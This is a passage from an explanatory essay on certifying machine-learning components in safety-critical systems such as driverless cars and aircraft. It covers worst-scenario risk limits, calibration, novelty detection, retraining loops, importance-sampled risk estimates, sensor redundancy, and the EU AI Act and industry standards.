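Suppose the tolerable risk is three deaths per million encounters. If workers make up 1 per cent of encounters, the total is 0.99 + 1, or about two per million, and the lorry passes. If they make up 10 per cent, the total is 10.9 per million and the lorry fails. To pass with that mix, its error rate with workers would have to fall to about one in 4,800.

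The sum is a straight-line function of the shares, so it is highest at an extreme of the range, and engineers need to check only the extremes. If the range includes every possible mix, one extreme consists entirely of encounters with workers, and the error rate in those encounters must fall to about one in 33,000. The condition then becomes a separate limit for each scenario, which is the worst-group objective used for the bird photographs, with risk in place of loss.

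A narrower range is less demanding but protects small groups less well. In the mix that passed, road workers accounted for 1 per cent of encounters but half of the deaths. To protect road workers in particular, a regulator would have to require the wider range or set a separate limit for them.

### When to distrust an output

The committee also wants every output to include a measure of uncertainty. Low uncertainty should guarantee high accuracy, and the system should act more cautiously when uncertainty is high. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, it can slow down and look again when it is closer, or turn up its headlights at night. If the object is unfamiliar and might move, the car should give it plenty of room.

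This works only if the measure of uncertainty is calibrated, so that predictions of where a pedestrian is heading made with 99 per cent confidence are right 99 per cent of the time. One common correction, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's logits by the same number. With two classes and logits of 4 and 0, the network gives the first class a probability of 98.2 per cent. If tests show that the network is overconfident, engineers can divide the logits by 2, which lowers this probability to 88.1 per cent. They have only one number to choose, so they need few examples, and a car can keep adjusting it because it detects within seconds where the pedestrian went.

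A single number corrects overconfidence only on average, so the network may remain overconfident about people in wheelchairs. The committee's guarantee also takes many tests to check. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need 300,000 confident outputs without a mistake to show that such outputs are wrong less than once in 100,000. More training data reduces only the uncertainty that comes from having too few examples, so it cannot help a camera see behind a parked van.

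Some inputs lie outside what a component has learned to handle. The committee therefore wants a novelty detector for each learned component, and another detector that reports when the system is leaving its operational design domain. Engineers can train the second detector on examples of the conditions just outside that domain. For a car limited to dry roads in daylight, these would include dusk, fog and rain. The detector will still make mistakes if it has to recognise fog through a camera.

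Novelty detectors are harder to assess. Engineers can leave some known kinds of object out of training and count how many of those objects the detector flags, but the result is informative only if future novelties resemble the ones left out. The committee admits that nobody can test whether they will before the system is in use. This gap is serious because the insect classifiers that flagged almost every aircraft missed most unfamiliar butterflies.

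### The outer loop

When a detector finds something new, the committee wants people to work out what it is, collect examples of it, retrain the system and verify it again. They may also have to change other software. If a new kind of vehicle appears on the roads, for example, the camera system must learn to recognise it and the route planner must learn how much room to leave. The committee calls this process the outer loop and considers it necessary for any system that works in a changing world.

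Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, suggests that an AI system could make some repairs itself, such as marking a new danger area for the route planner or preparing data for retraining. He follows the safety researcher Nancy Leveson in treating safety as a control problem. The controllers are the companies, regulators and politicians responsible for the system, and they have to correct for budget cuts and staff losses as well as new objects on the road.

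Verification takes the most work in the loop, because retraining can change a network's behaviour in every scenario. A car that has learned about mattresses may get worse at noticing cyclists, so the separate team has to test every scenario again. A quick loop can also fail to fix the original fault, as when Waymo's cars returned to the freeways with new software and drove into closed lanes again. The loop cannot help the first time a car meets something new, when safety depends on the detector and on how cautiously the car responds.

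### Ten research gaps

The National Academies committee lists ten gaps in research, which fall into five groups by purpose:

| Purpose | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Collecting the right data | Tools for specifying and gathering data; public data sets divided into scenarios |
| Training for every scenario | Algorithms and theory for scenario-based learning |
| Removing misleading correlations | Practical ways to prevent or detect them; explanations of outputs that take less labour to produce |
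| Expressing doubt | General ways to represent uncertainty about complex predictions, such as the shape of a tumour; general ways to calibrate it |
| Checking the result | Proofs for larger networks and more useful rules; tests of whole systems throughout their working lives; measures for particular scenarios and tasks |

The plan depends on both novelty detection and the outer loop, but neither has its own entry. The committee discusses them elsewhere as open problems, asking, for example, whether anyone can estimate how many kinds of object are missing from a training set.

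Researchers have done the least work on testing whole systems. The committee defines reliability as good performance in expected conditions, robustness as good performance in slightly different conditions, and resilience as the ability to cope with or recover from the unexpected. Machine-learning researchers have mostly measured the reliability of single components. They have recently paid more attention to robustness but have hardly studied resilience.

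### Training without a fixed distribution

Dietterich calls the goal behind scenario-based data "distribution-independent accuracy", meaning accuracy that does not depend on how often each kind of input occurs. Engineers would deliberately collect examples of every case, including rare ones, then check how the trained network behaves on inputs that fall between those examples and collect more where it behaves badly.

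One of Dietterich's examples is AdvSim, a method for finding dangerous traffic situations. It starts with a recording of an expert driving among other road users, changes how some of the other vehicles accelerate and steer, and simulates what the car's sensors would detect. It keeps the change that causes the most trouble. With these changes, collisions rose by 376 per cent. After engineers retrained the driving system on these cases as well, collisions still occurred in 17.7 per cent of them. Dietterich noted that nobody had yet established how much additional rounds would help.

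Searching over the movements of vehicles is much easier than searching over pixels, but the simulator has to be realistic. The search also produces far more collisions than normal driving would, so the collision rate it finds is not an estimate of the risk on the road. To estimate that, engineers need to know how common each situation is. They can simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur and then correct for this:

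estimated risk = average over simulated runs of [*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*)] × harm in run *s*

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability of situation *s* on the road and *Q*(*s*) is its probability in the simulation. Suppose a child runs into the road in one trip out of a million, and the simulation includes this in one run out of ten. Each collision with the child then counts as 1/100,000 of a collision. If 1,000 runs produce 20 such collisions, the estimate is 20 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 1,000, or one collision in five million trips. If the child ran into the road as rarely in the simulation as on real trips, engineers would need about five million runs to see one collision on average.

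Dietterich also described a test of a system that detects runways from the air. The system failed on 57.2 per cent of cases chosen by a search method and 0.6 per cent of cases chosen at random. After correction, the estimated probability of failure was 0.58 per cent, close to the rate for random cases.

So engineers can ignore how common each situation is when training the system, but they must account for it when estimating risk. If they underestimate *P* for children running into the road by a factor of ten, they underestimate that part of the risk by the same factor.

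### Staying close to a straight line

A network can fit every training example and still behave wildly between them. Dietterich therefore proposed checking how far it departs from a straight line between neighbouring examples. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be two neighbouring inputs, *f* the function the network has learned, and α a number between 0 and 1. The quantity to check is

largest, over all α, of | *f*(α*x*₁ + (1 − α)*x*₂) − [α*f*(*x*₁) + (1 − α)*f*(*x*₂)] |

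The first term is the network's output at a point between the two inputs. The expression in square brackets is the height of the straight line at the same point.

Suppose a network estimates a car's braking distance in winter from the temperature of the road. Its training examples include 90 metres at −10°C and 40 metres at 10°C, so a straight line between them gives 65 metres at 0°C. If the network outputs 20 metres there, the check raises an alarm because the two values differ by 45 metres. Dietterich would then have engineers measure the real distance at the point of greatest difference, add it to the training data, retrain the network and repeat the check until it raises no more alarms.

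If the network's output at 0°C is 66 metres, only 1 metre from the line, and it also stays near the line at other temperatures, it passes the check. But ice is most slippery close to melting, and the real distance at 0°C might be 150 metres. The network would then be dangerously wrong, and the check would give nobody a reason to measure the real distance. The check would instead flag a network that correctly output 150 metres, because that is 85 metres from the line. The check detects departures from a straight line, which are errors only where the true relationship is nearly straight.

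The idea is also hard to apply to images. Averaging two photographs of a pedestrian in different places produces an image of two faint pedestrians, and averaging the labels does not produce a correct answer. Dietterich therefore wants to interpolate between descriptions of a scene, such as positions and speeds, as AdvSim does. If a scenario has *k* such quantities, engineers would take each example with its *k* nearest neighbours and check all the weighted averages of the group. The check would not cover anything outside these groups, such as a road at −30°C. Methods for finding the largest difference exist, but Dietterich warned that they might not work on large networks. He added that no single validation method is enough to ensure safety.

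The committee makes a similar assumption, that the right response to an input between two examples lies roughly between their labels. Safety depends on this because nobody can collect data for every possible input. The method is therefore most useful where engineers have a physical reason to expect smooth behaviour and have placed their examples close together.

### Two components instead of one

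If engineers cannot make one component reliable enough, they can add another. The committee suggests supporting cameras with radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Suppose a camera system and a radar system each overlook an obstacle once in 10,000 uses. The probability that both overlook it is

P(camera fails) × P(radar fails, given that the camera has failed)

If the failures are independent, the second factor is also one in 10,000, and the pair fails once in 100 million uses.

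Now suppose that 1 per cent of uses are in heavy rain, where each system fails once in 100 uses, and that neither fails in other weather. Each still fails once in 10,000 uses overall. Even if their failures in the rain are independent, both systems fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 of all uses, or one in a million. That is 100 times the rate in the first calculation, because rain makes both systems more likely to fail, although they share no software and no defect.

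Butler and Finelli accepted the assumption that hardware faults are independent, because engineers can give each computer its own housing and power supply. Design mistakes come from human reasoning, and engineers have no comparable way to isolate them. Butler and Finelli's main objection to assuming that programs fail independently is that tests can disprove the assumption but cannot confirm it when joint failures are so rare. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in ten billion hours, but the true figure might be once in ten million. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failure in either case, and engineers who then assumed independence could overstate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

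About 30,000 uses without a failure would support the claimed failure rate for the camera or the radar alone, but testing the claimed rate for the pair directly would take 300 million. Engineers who multiply the two individual rates avoid nearly all of those trials by assuming that the systems fail independently. That assumption is more reasonable for sensors that work on different physical principles than for two networks trained on the same photographs.

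Redundancy was easier to use in SATzilla, the solver portfolio in Dietterich's 2016 address, because a logic solver can check its own solutions. *SATzilla* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2008) starts from the observation that no solver is best on every problem. Combining solvers helps most when they are slow on different problems. A solver usually fails by running out of time, so another can then solve the problem without overriding a correct answer.

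A camera and a radar can disagree, and the car may have no way to check which is right. A car that brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle will miss fewer obstacles. But if each sensor gives a false alarm once in 1,000 uses, and they rarely do so at the same time, the car will brake unnecessarily about once in 500 uses, and sudden braking can cause a crash.

### Law and standards

The committee's plan is non-binding advice to researchers. The closest thing to it in European law is Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to maintain it throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state the level of accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. They must make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through redundancy, including backup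 and fail-safe plans. They must also take suitable measures against adversarial examples and tampering with training data.

Article 15 sets no numerical limit and does not require a separate figure for each scenario. A supplier could therefore report a high average that hides a failure in snow. However, other articles require suppliers to identify foreseeable risks and to use training data that suit the system's purpose.

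The Act also leaves cars and aircraft to their own sectors' laws, which legislators are to align with its requirements over time. Article 15 therefore does not apply directly to driverless taxis or collision-avoidance systems, though it does apply to AI used as a safety component in electricity supply or road traffic management. As adopted in 2024, the Act set a start date of 2 August 2026 for these and other stand-alone high-risk systems, and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting technical standards were not ready.

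Technical standards are more specific than the law, but engineers wrote most of them for conventional software. ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electronics. ISO 21448 covers cases where everything works as designed but the car meets a situation it cannot handle, which is closer to the mattress problem. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. According to the National Academies committee, many safety standards do not directly address machine learning, and some forbid certain uses of it.

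Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, expects engineers to trace each part of a program to a written requirement. The individual parameters of a learned component have no such requirements, because the component's specification is largely its training data. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) addresses what evidence certifiers should accept instead. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its drafts apply the traditional approach to the data as well as the software, so engineers have to define the component's operational design domain and show that the data cover it.

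The drafts cover only models that stop learning before they enter service, so each pass through the outer loop would produce a new model that needs approval before it can fly. This protects passengers from a bad update, but a known fault stays in service longer unless the airline stops using the system in the meantime.
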